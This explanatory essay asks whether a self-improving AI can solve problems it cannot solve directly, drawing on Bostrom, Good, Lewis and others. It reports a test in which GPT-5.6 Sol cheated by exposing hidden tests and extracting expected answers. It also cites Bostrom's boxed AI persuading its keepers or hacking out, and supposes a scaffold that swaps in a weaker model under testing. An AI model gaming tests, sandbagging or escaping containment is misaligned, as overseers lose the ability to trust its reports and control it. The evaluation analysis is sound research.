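# Does an AI that can improve itself count as able to solve problems it cannot solve directly?

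## The question and where it comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that fails at a task may succeed if it is first allowed to write itself a better tool, retrain itself on practice problems, or draw up a plan for other machines to carry out. Whether it was able to do the task all along is partly a philosophical question about the word "able" and partly an empirical one about how often these steps work. The question also matters in practice, because people who assess AI systems have to decide what to report.

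An invented case shows the difficulty. A mathematician gives a language model a problem whose solution a computer program can check. The model makes a thousand attempts, and the checker rejects every one. The mathematician then gives the model a cluster of computers, a week, and permission to retrain itself. The model writes several thousand easier problems in the same area, attempts them, and trains a copy of itself on the attempts that the checker accepts. It repeats the process with harder problems. On the seventh day, without any hints from people, the retrained copy solves the original problem.

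Two people could agree about everything that happened during the week and still disagree about whether the first model could solve the problem. One might say it couldn't, because that model still exists, unchanged, and would fail on the thousand-and-first attempt as it did on the others. The other might say it could, because the mathematician supplied only machines and time and got a solution.

### What happens during the week

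A *model* here is a trained neural network: a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, its architecture, together with the numbers those operations use, its *weights*. A large language model has billions of weights or more. Running the model means feeding text in and computing, for every possible next fragment of text, the probability that it comes next. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, the output is

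$$p(\text{next fragment} \mid \text{text so far};\ \theta).$$

A small program picks a fragment according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so a thousand attempts at one problem can give a thousand different answers, which is why the mathematician makes so many. If each attempt had even a 0.3% chance of success, independently of the others, a thousand failures in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. So the failures are good evidence that the first model's chance per attempt is very small.

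However, the model does not learn from these attempts. Running it does not change $\theta$, so the last attempt starts from the same place as the first unless another program stores the failed attempts and feeds them back in as text.

Training is the process that changes the weights. A program scores the model's output on a set of examples with a number $L$, the loss, which is high when the output is far from what the examples call for. It then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, and takes a small step that way:

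$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a great many times. *Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from weights an earlier round of training has already produced, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In the invented case the examples are the model's own accepted solutions, and the result is a second file of weights. The second model is a *successor* of the first: a new or retrained model that an earlier one produced, wholly or in part.

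A language model only outputs text, so it cannot start a training run by itself. It needs a *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it take many steps, use tools and keep notes. The scaffold reads the model's output, recognises a command in it, such as one to start a job on the cluster, executes the command and feeds the result back as new text. The *tools* are what the scaffold lets the model use, such as the proof checker, a web search or a program that runs code. A *system* is a model together with its prompts, tools, memory and the program that runs it. Strictly speaking, a system did the retraining, and "permission to retrain itself" means that the scaffold had access to the weights and the cluster.

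A system's *direct ability* is what it can do without first changing itself or acquiring new means. An *indirect route* is a way to reach a goal by first changing the system, adding to its means or making another system. The first model had little or no direct ability to solve the problem, but it had an indirect route that worked. The question is whether having such a route is enough to say that the model "could" solve the problem.

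### Three kinds of indirect route

One kind of route changes the solver itself, as in the retraining case. This includes fine-tuning a copy and training an entirely new successor. In both, a different set of weights produces the final answer.

In a second kind of route, the model gains tools or a better scaffold while its weights stay the same. Suppose that instead of retraining, the model spends the week writing one program that searches through possible proofs and another that records which approaches have failed. The same $\theta$ that failed a thousand times now succeeds with these programs, but still fails without them. Changes to the scaffold and to the weights both count as *self-improvement*, meaning that a system raises its own performance by altering its scaffold, its weights or its successor.

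The third kind is to write a plan that something else carries out. Suppose the task is to make a gram of a new chemical compound. A language model can't handle chemicals, and retraining won't change that, but it can write a procedure for an automated laboratory to follow. The compound gets made, although the model never acquires the ability to make it. The line between this and tool use is blurred, since a search program is also a set of instructions that a machine carries out. As a rough test, the model has written a plan if the result would still arrive with the model switched off after writing, and it is using a tool if it has to keep working with what comes back.

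An AI can chain different kinds of routes, and most of the routes people worry about are chains. A model might write a plan that earns money, use the money to rent computers, and train a successor on them.

### Direct and indirect reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The third chapter describes three ways an intellect might far exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a very large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

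Bostrom then compares what the three could achieve, and the result depends on whether indirect means count. They differ in direct reach, perhaps with no definite order among them. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, numbers help most with work that divides into parts, and some problems may be solvable only through quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

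The three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach because each could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two, and through them do whatever they can do. Bostrom puts present-day humans in the same class, assuming they will one day build a superintelligence, and a serious objection to counting indirect routes starts from this claim. He also recognizes that, despite this equal reach, any of the three could produce the others much sooner than people could produce the first superintelligence.

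One of his qualifications is close to the retraining case. He writes that there may be problems that a quality superintelligence can solve and a loosely organised collective cannot, except by first amplifying its own intelligence. As with the first model, the question is whether a system that can solve a problem only by this indirect route counts as able to solve it.

Bostrom makes a stronger claim in the sixth chapter. He argues that if an AI is skilled enough at improving intelligence, every other intellectual ability is within its indirect reach, because it can build whatever faculties it lacks, including political judgement and empathy. He is arguing against the picture of an advanced AI as a brilliant but socially hopeless engineer, though he grants that an early system might look like that. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's guide to this chapter, gives the example that strong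 skills in AI research might let an AI build its own social skills.

In Bostrom's account, skill at strategy is a candidate for that role, as is skill at AI research. A system that excels at strategy might get itself improved by arranging matters so that human programmers choose to work on it. Others would carry out this plan, and the result would be a changed solver.

The strength of the claim depends on its conditions, and Bostrom's are generous. He writes of "sufficient" skill without saying how much that is. In the limiting case, he considers a patient system that faces no intelligent opposition, and asks only whether it could eventually spread across a large part of the accessible universe. That case has no deadline, whereas the mathematician's model had a week. A solution that arrived after a century would have been of little use to anyone asking what the model could do.

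Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* separates the steps more clearly. It is an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. According to the entry, skill at programming may lead to self-improvement, which may lead to capabilities the system did not have before. The entry also distinguishes self-improvement from general intelligence, the capacity to learn many different domains. Under some hypotheses, self-improvement requires general intelligence, but nobody has established that these hypotheses are right. If they are wrong, a fairly narrow system could solve a wide range of problems indirectly, by first improving itself.

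*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed a different step in the argument. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size and complexity that gave humans their great physical power. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had brought no such power. On his argument, a gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in what one can get done. This objection doesn't weaken the retraining case, where the task is purely intellectual and a program checks the answer, but it is much stronger against plans that have to succeed in the physical world.

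### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea is older than Bostrom's terms for it. The statistician Irving John Good published it in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a research lecture for IBM. Good argued that once a machine is good enough, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and people will then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. As in the retraining case, the first machine only has to produce the machine that will solve these problems.

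Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

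The first step of this argument is fairly sound. By assumption, people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work, provided that there is room for improvement. An explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one at least about as easy to find. That does not follow from the definition alone, and neither does any rate of improvement. The invented case does not depend on an explosion or its speed, since a single round of improvement is enough to raise the question.

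Good's two versions also start from different assumptions. The 1959 machine only has to be good enough at design, whereas the 1965 machine already surpasses everyone at everything, so indirect routes only add things that no human could do either. Bostrom's claim about indirect reach descends from the weaker 1959 premise, which is the relevant one here because it allows a system to be poor at most tasks and still be able to do them indirectly.

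Good (1962) suspected that programming techniques alone might not be enough to build such machines, and that engineers might have to build random-looking networks structured somewhat like the brain. By 1965 he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, but declined to guess what design principles they would use.

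Good was wrong about the date, since he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who quoted the forecast of the date in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would not be humankind's tool at all.

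### Who needs an answer

Two groups of people have a practical stake in the question, and they lean in opposite directions.

The first group argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe if it had the wrong goals. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's argument that machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, and then spot further opportunities to improve. Writers in this group use indirect routes to answer the objection that the AI lacks some skill it would need. In Bostrom's sixth chapter, for example, an AI confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers into letting it out, or might break out by hacking. If it can do neither, he writes, it might first have to improve its own intelligence until it can. In that case, "it could escape if it wanted to" is true only if indirect routes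 count and the AI can take this one while under guard.

The second group tests models and reports that they cannot do certain things. A tester's evidence is a record of how often a particular model failed with a particular scaffold and set of tools. Readers infer from such a record that the model cannot do the task, even when the tester does not. Suppose a tester had examined the mathematician's model the day before the week began and had written that it could not solve the problem. That statement would have been correct about the model's direct ability, and a thousand failures would have supported it well. But a reader who took it to mean that no solution would come from that model and a cluster of computers would have been wrong within eight days.

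The two groups can therefore contradict each other about the same model even when they agree on the facts. The tester reports that the model cannot break into a well-defended computer network, because it failed every time. The person worried about catastrophe replies that it could, given a month to build better tools. Neither claim is enough for a company that has to decide how closely to guard the model, and whose safety policy may tie its precautions to test results. The company also has to know whether the model could get that much time, the computers and access to its own weights, and whether anyone would notice it using them.

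## What it means to say that a system can do something

The tester and the person worried about catastrophe could both be right if they use "can" in different senses. Philosophers have long studied the word, mostly as it applies to people, and some of their proposals also apply to machines.

In the weakest sense of "can", someone can do a thing if nothing about them or their situation rules it out. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) show in *Agentive Modals* that this sense is too weak. Their example is Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits a dartboard. At a crucial point in a game of darts, she asks to take her parent's turn and says that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. She might hit it, since nothing rules out a lucky throw. But her claim isn't clearly true, because people who say "I can" offer something close to a guarantee, and Susie is in no position to offer one.

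### Succeeding if one tries

The *conditional analysis* builds the guarantee in. Mandelkern and colleagues trace the idea to David Hume, and it is close to the everyday phrase "could do it if it wanted to". If $S$ is a person or system and $G$ is the thing to be done, then

$$S \text{ can do } G \iff \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } G,\ S \text{ would do } G.$$

To assess the right-hand side, we imagine the situation most like the actual one in which $S$ tries, and ask whether $S$ succeeds. It is unclear whether Susie would hit the bullseye if she tried, which fits our reluctance to accept her claim. But if she tried to say "The world is everything that is the case", she would succeed, so she can say it, although small children hardly ever do. The analysis separates what someone is unlikely to do from what they are unable to do. We need the same distinction for language models, because they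 would produce a great many texts on request that they almost never produce otherwise.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples in both directions. J. L. Austin (1956) described a skilled golfer who misses an easy shot. Most people would say that he was able to make it. But because he did try, the situation in which he tries that is most like the actual one is the actual one itself. He misses in that situation, so the analysis wrongly implies that he was unable to make the shot.

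Keith Lehrer (1968) attacked from the other side. In the version that Mandelkern and colleagues use, Larry has a pathological phobia of red candy, and nothing could induce him to take a piece from the bowl in front of him. Most people would say that he isn't able to take one. To apply the analysis, we have to imagine the situation most like the actual one in which he tries. With the phobia he never tries, so in the imagined situation he doesn't have it. Without it, he reaches out and takes a candy. The conditional is therefore true, and the analysis makes Larry able to do what he plainly can't. The supposition that he tries has removed the very thing that stopped him. (Mandelkern and colleagues are not fully convinced by the middle step, since a phobia might also spoil an attempt, but they accept it for the sake of argument.)

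Many language models are in a position like Larry's. They might well succeed at certain tasks if they tried, but they don't try because their developers have trained them to refuse. It seems right to say that Larry is unable, but a tester can't conclude the same about a model, because somebody else may find a wording that the model does not refuse.

### A version for models

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning models without assuming that the models are agents. They define a model as able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is an attempt at the task.

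Harding and Sharadin use "model" to mean only the architecture and the weights. They count the prompt, the program that picks each fragment of text and the rest of the scaffold as *background conditions*. Testers know that changing these can greatly change a model's results. In their view, such a change doesn't alter the ability but only brings it out better or worse, much as good lighting helps an expert to recognise a forged vase. So a model that refuses a request in one wording but carries it out competently in another is able to do the task, because one suitable set of conditions is enough.

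The definition makes it much harder to show that a model can't do something, because that claim covers every set of background conditions, including those no tester has thought of. The thousand failures in the mathematician's case are strong evidence about one prompt and one scaffold, but much weaker evidence about other prompts and scaffolds.

Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary model called UNIFORM to show why success has to be reliable. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each fragment of text at random, with every fragment in its vocabulary equally likely. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 fragments and that a correct proof of the mathematician's problem is 100 fragments long. The chance that UNIFORM prints exactly this proof is

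$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100} = 10^{-500},$$

which is greater than zero. In the weakest sense of "can", then, UNIFORM can prove the theorem, and can also write any other text of any length. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few claims of ability are really true of it. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task, and for some harmful ones they think a single success might be cause for concern.

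Reliable success is still not enough to show that a system can do something. Someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries can sort that collection perfectly but may be unable to spot a forgery elsewhere. Harding and Sharadin cite research that found a similar problem in BERT, an early language model. BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

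This is why the definition mentions attempts. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test for whether an output is an attempt at a task. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

In their example, a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may still print 57, but it isn't adding. The results in the table are as expected.

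| Instruction before the question | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Attempt at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer changes | Still 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | Still 57 | Still 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Answer may change | Answer may change | No |

An attempt doesn't have to succeed. Suppose a model answers 67 to the original question and 68 to the altered one, and rewording either question doesn't change its answer. It passes the test even though its sums are wrong. "Trying" here means only that outputs depend on inputs in a certain pattern, and it requires no will or desire.

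In an evaluation, the tester runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. If they succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. A test of behaviour also can't distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same outputs. And if the tester has to discard most of the outputs, the rest provide only weak evidence.

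The definition allows some indirect ways of solving a problem and leaves the status of others unclear. Instead of retraining, the model might write a search program. If that program counts as a background condition, the model was able to solve the problem all along. However, Harding and Sharadin think a sufficiently complex scaffold is better treated as a change to the architecture, which makes a new model, and they don't specify exactly how complex it must be. Retraining changes the weights, so on their definition the retrained copy is a different model.

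A more serious gap for this question is that the definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, no matter who creates them. A scaffold that takes a team of engineers a year to build counts just as much as one the model writes for itself in an hour. Someone deciding how closely to guard a model needs to know whether it depends on engineers to build the scaffold or can write it itself.

### Succeeding by trying something else

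Mandelkern and colleagues repair the conditional analysis to close this gap. They point out that a person may be able to do one thing by trying to do another. Their clearest example is David, a healthy man who can breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to breathe normally, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would become abnormal. But if he tried to write a paper, he would breathe normally without noticing.

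Their *act-conditional analysis* therefore adds a choice of actions. Let $\mathcal{A}_S$ be the set of actions that are *practically available* to $S$, which means roughly the ones that $S$ could sensibly settle on. Then

$$S \text{ can do } G \iff \text{for some } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}_S,\ \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } A,\ S \text{ would do } G.$$

The simple analysis is the special case in which $A$ is $G$ itself. Allowing $A$ to differ from $G$ also handles the earlier counterexamples. Suppose that a gust of wind carried the golfer's ball off course, but that he would have reached the green by aiming to the right of a certain tree. Then he could have tried something that would have worked. Larry, given his phobia, could not sensibly decide to take a candy, so that action is not in his set and the analysis counts him as unable to take one.

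The formula does not require $A$ to resemble $G$ or to finish quickly. Let $G$ be solving the mathematician's problem and $A$ be starting the retraining. If the system tried to start the retraining, it would succeed, since it only has to print the right command. A week later, the retrained copy would produce a solution. If the copy's solution counts as the system's own, then on the first day the system was already able to solve the problem, although every direct attempt would have failed. The search program is a simpler case because the same weights produce the answer.

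Harding and Sharadin's test can also show whether a command is an attempt to start retraining. If it is, the command should change to match when somebody moves the file of practice problems, but not when somebody only rewords the instructions.

The analysis also clarifies the disagreement about the week. Mandelkern and colleagues note that a claim of ability can involve two times, when the agent has the ability and when it acts. It is false that on Monday the system can solve the problem that same day, but it may be true that on Monday the system can solve it by Sunday. People who disagree about whether the first model could solve the problem may have different deadlines in mind.

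Whether a system can do something also depends on how certain success has to be. Training runs often disappoint, and if it is unclear whether this one would work, the claim about Sunday is no more clearly true than Susie's claim about the bullseye. Mandelkern and colleagues are more lenient about general claims, which concern what happens in enough normal cases. They say that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a certain difficult shot even if he misses it half the time, because few people do better. In the same way, "systems like this can solve problems like that, given a week" could be true even if some attempts fail, depending on how often retraining works.

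### The safe

The result of the act-conditional analysis depends on which actions count as available. Suppose you don't know the combination to a locked safe. You are physically capable of dialling the right numbers, and if you dialled them, the safe would open. So if dialling them counts as an available action, the analysis implies that you are able to open this safe, and any other safe with a dial.

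Mandelkern and colleagues discuss a close parallel. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and may press only one. The seventh wins a prize, but she doesn't know that. In a second version, she is in a falling aeroplane, where one button turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot and Lizzie said "I can", they would be right to blame her afterwards. So for an action to count as available, the agent must normally know that it is a way of reaching the goal.

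However, a bystander who knows about the seventh button might say that Lizzie can win the prize just by pressing it. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this as a second, *objective* reading, in which the actions available to an agent depend on all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. They take the usual reading to be *subjective*, meaning that the available actions depend only on what the agent knows.

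The objective reading is useless for most intellectual tasks. The solution to the mathematician's problem is a proof, which is a piece of text, and the first model could print that text, since language models can copy out text. On the objective reading, then, the first model could already solve the problem directly, and so could any other model able to reproduce a text of that length. A proof is like the combination to a safe, because the difficulty is in knowing what to write rather than in writing it down. Claims about what AI systems can work out therefore need the subjective reading, or something close to it.

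But the subjective reading, taken strictly, seems to rule out too much, because people often set out to do things before they know how. The computer scientist Robert C. Moore addressed this problem in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985), which observed that most work on planning in AI assumed an agent with complete knowledge of its situation. Programs treated a goal as achievable if the agent was physically able to perform some action that would bring it about. The safe example comes from a version of the paper issued by SRI International in 1984, in which Moore wrote that it would be "highly misleading" to claim that an agent could open a safe by dialling the combination unless the agent knew it.

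Moore then gave the agent a piece of paper with the combination written on it. The agent hasn't read it, so it still doesn't know the combination, but it can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling the number. At the outset, the agent only needs to know a plan whose early steps supply the knowledge that the later steps require.

This takes more than owning the paper. The agent has to know now that it will know the combination after reading, or it would have no reason to begin. Moore therefore built a logic in which an agent can reason about its own future knowledge. In this logic $\text{KNOW}(a, P)$ means that agent $a$ knows that $P$ is true, and two of its principles are

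$$\text{KNOW}(a,P) \rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{KNOW}(a,P) \rightarrow \text{KNOW}(a,\text{KNOW}(a,P)).$$

Moore's first principle about knowledge is that whatever an agent knows is true. He included it because believing that a plan will work doesn't make an agent able to carry it out. An agent that reads the wrong combination off a piece of paper can't open the safe with it, however confident it is. The second principle is that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. This matters when a later step needs two facts, one that the agent already has and one that it plans to find out, because the agent has to be able to work out in advance that it will then have both.

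Moore's answer sensibly counts some indirect routes as ability and excludes others. A system that doesn't know a fact but knows where to look it up is able to answer the question, and a system that doesn't know how to use a program but knows that the manual explains it is able to use the program. Lizzie isn't able to win the prize, because she has no way to find out which button to press before she uses up her one try.

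A person who does not have the combination written down is a harder case. They might know that the safe has a million possible combinations and that trying them all in order is bound to open it. At ten seconds each, this would take up to 116 days. They would know when they had found the right combination, because the safe would open. It would be odd to say they cannot open the safe if they have all year, or that they can if the owner is due back in an hour.

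The answer is harder to extend to retraining. Moore assumed for simplicity that agents draw every valid conclusion from what they know, and compared this to ignoring friction in physics. The assumption is harmless in the safe example, because the combination doesn't follow from anything the agent knows. But if a model knows the axioms, the proof does follow from what it knows, so in Moore's logic it would already know that the theorem was true and would have no use for a week of retraining. The first model lacks the skill to find the proof, which Moore's idealised agent can't lack. The computer scientist Singh makes the related point that Moore and others studied the knowledge an agent needs to execute plans, and did not study know-how itself.

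A natural extension of Moore's condition lets the early steps supply skills and tools as well as facts. The extended condition clearly covers a system that writes itself a calculator before doing a long multiplication, since the system can know beforehand that this will work. The retraining case is less clear. The first model might know how to generate practice problems, use the checker and start a training run without knowing whether a week of this would be enough. If so, it had a promising plan but lacked the knowledge that Moore's account requires. The success on the seventh day doesn't prove that the model knew on the first day that the plan would work.

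### What counts as doing it

So far the goal $G$ has stayed fixed while the sense of "can" has varied. Every test also needs a *success condition*, the rule for what counts as having done the task, and changing that rule can change the verdict as much as changing the sense of "can".

A recent test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model made by OpenAI, shows how large the effect can be. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

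The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

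METR worked out the time horizon in three ways from the same attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is more than twenty times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer notes that the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, while the lowest is roughly level with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and the highest is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve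 METR's post before publication, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The first and third treatments measure success at different goals. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model writes the required program within the rules, while counting it as success measures how well the model gets the test to accept its submission. The model's behaviour is the same under both treatments, and "can" means succeeding half the time in each.

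Discarding the cheating attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure. Suppose the model copies the expected answer from a hidden file. If the tester changed only that file, the model's output would change even though nothing relevant to the task had. By their test, the output is not an attempt at the task, and the tester should discard it. But this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding attempts also makes the model look better than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise have failed. METR's standard rule has the opposite bias if the model often cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly.

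What should count as solving a problem depends on why someone is asking. A company that wants a working program should count only programs that work, since one that merely fools the tests is worthless to it. Someone who wants to know whether a model could break into a computer network has no reason to exclude methods the tester failed to foresee, because a real intruder wouldn't be bound by the test's rules.

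Whether an indirect route counts also depends on how the goal is defined. If the mathematician wants these particular weights to print a correct proof without help, the first model couldn't do it, and a week of retraining doesn't change that. But if the goal is to have a correct proof by the seventh day, retraining is one way to reach it.

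## Having an ability and being able to acquire one

Suppose a correct proof is due by Sunday. The mathematician's model would meet the deadline, and so would a model that could write out the proof on the Monday morning before, if asked. But the second model already has the ability, whereas the first needs a week of retraining to produce a copy that has it.

Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the fourth century BC, in *De Anima* II.5. His example is grammar, which for the Greeks included reading and writing. Someone who has never studied it is a "knower" only in the sense that human beings can learn. Someone who has studied it knows it even while doing something else, and can use the knowledge at will unless something outside interferes. Someone who is looking at a letter and recognising it as an A is using the knowledge. The first two people both have a potential, but the untaught person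 must first be changed by learning, while the taught person only has to start using what they know. Aristotle also notes that we say both a boy and a grown man can be a general, but in different senses.

The phrase "could do it if it wanted to" fits the person who has studied. On Monday, the mathematician's model is more like the person who hasn't, since it has failed a thousand times and would probably fail again. Once its training ends, the retrained copy is like the person who has studied.

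However, Aristotle's lowest level is very broad, since it includes everyone who could ever learn to read. Among AI systems, it would include both a model that could gain a skill with one night of training and a model that could gain it only after years of new research.

### Which facts to hold fixed

The philosopher David Lewis gave a more flexible account while discussing whether a time traveller could kill his own grandfather. As Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, observed, an ape can't speak Finnish, but he could, because nothing about his larynx or nervous system ruled it out. He then warned readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter, because he had no training in the language and so couldn't speak it. Both statements about him are true. To say that something can happen, on his account, is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines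 which facts those are:

$$S \text{ can do } G \text{, relative to the facts } F \iff S\text{'s doing } G \text{ is compatible with } F.$$

Adding facts to $F$ can only shorten the list of things $S$ can do. If $F$ contains only the architecture of the mathematician's model, the model can solve the problem, since the retrained copy has the same architecture and solves it. If we add that the model has its original weights on Monday, it can still solve the problem by Sunday. If we add that the weights stay the same all week, it cannot, except by a lucky guess. So two people who agree that $F$ should include facts about the weights may still disagree about whether to hold them fixed for a moment or for the whole week.

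Lewis thought either choice of facts could be reasonable, as long as the speaker doesn't switch between them mid-argument. But he held that facts about the future don't ordinarily count when we say what someone can do. Suppose the mathematician loses interest on Monday afternoon and the retraining never happens. That the model was never going to be retrained is a fact about the future, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model couldn't have solved the problem by Sunday. Whether the scaffold has access to the cluster on Monday is a fact about the present, so it does count.

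The account is too permissive as it stands. Garrett gives some counterexamples in his article for a journal issue marking fifty years since Lewis's paper (see Garrett and Joaquin 2026, *Introduction to the Special Issue*). He assumes that Lewis meant logical compatibility. There is no contradiction in an ape with an ape's larynx speaking Finnish, so on this reading the ape can speak it. Garrett's speaking Finnish is also compatible with Donald Trump's being president, so he can speak Finnish relative to that fact, which is absurd. Reading "compatible" as "compatible given the laws of nature" may deal with the ape, but it doesn't help much with language models, because the laws of nature allow the first model to print the proof by chance. The account therefore also needs to require reliable success, as Harding and Sharadin do.

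In notes published after his death, which Garrett also discusses, Lewis suggested instead that someone is able to do a thing if there is no obstacle to it. He defined an obstacle as something that would prevent it and that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different." Garrett objects that no obstacle of this kind explains why he can't sit and stand at the same time. For self-improvement, though, the idea captures how robust an inability is, which the 1976 account leaves out. A system that lacks a skill only because it needs a permission an administrator could easily grant faces a much less robust obstacle than one that needs a training method nobody has invented.

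### The dead wire

On the conditional analysis, a system can do whatever it would do if it tried. This analysis has difficulty with systems that become able by trying. Philosophers discovered the difficulty while working on *dispositions*, such as being fragile or irritable, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. The obvious analysis of a disposition is also a conditional. For example, on this analysis a wire is live if and only if current would flow were a conductor to touch it.

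C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample in 1994. In Hájek's retelling in *Minkish dispositions*, a dead wire is connected to a machine called an electro-fink, which detects exactly when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is then true, even though the wire is dead while nothing touches it. Martin also set the machine to a "reverse cycle", in which it makes a live wire dead on contact, so the wire is live although no current would flow if a conductor touched it. (Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, uses the names the other way round.) The conditional can therefore be true of a dead wire and false of a live one.

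We can build the same arrangement around the mathematician's model. Suppose its scaffold has a standing instruction: whenever the checker has rejected a thousand attempts at a problem, generate easier problems, retrain a copy of the model on the accepted solutions, and let the copy try the original problem. Suppose also that this would work for the problem at hand. Then it is true on Monday that the system would solve the problem within a week if it tried, even though no weights capable of finding the proof exist anywhere yet. The attempt would create the ability that the conditional was supposed to detect.

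A tester who sees only the problem and the proof would have trouble telling this system from a slow one that had the skill all along. Conversely, if a scaffold switched to a weaker model whenever it detected a test, the system would fail the test even though the stronger model still had the ability.

The electro-fink acts instantly and retraining takes a week, but speed isn't essential to the example. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, pointed out that many dispositions take time to operate, as when tiny cracks accumulate before something breaks. He replaced Martin's reverse-cycle machine with a circuit-breaker, and the flow of current with a current strong enough, and lasting long enough, to electrocute someone. The circuit-breaker only has to act before the electrocution is complete. Similarly, the retraining only has to finish before somebody withdraws the request.

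### Lewis's repair, applied to self-improvement

Lewis accepted that Martin had refuted the simple analysis, and he proposed a more complicated one. When a fragile glass breaks, some property of the glass joins with the blow to cause the breaking. Lewis's idea is that the glass is fragile if it has such a property now, whatever would happen to that property if someone struck the glass. In full:

> A thing $x$ is disposed at time $t$ to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if $x$ has some intrinsic property $B$ at $t$, and there is a later time $t'$, such that if $x$ underwent $s$ at $t$ and kept $B$ until $t'$, then $s$ and $x$'s having $B$ would together be an *x-complete cause* of $x$'s giving $r$.

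An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, regardless of its surroundings. A cause is $x$-complete if it includes every contributing property intrinsic to $x$, even if it leaves out events elsewhere. Lewis added this clause to deal with a glass that has half of what it needs to break and would gain the other half when struck. The half it already has would help cause the breaking but wouldn't be a complete cause, so the unstruck glass isn't fragile. Similarly, the dead wire's copper would help carry the current, but the wire would also need to be live, a further property that the machine would have to supply.

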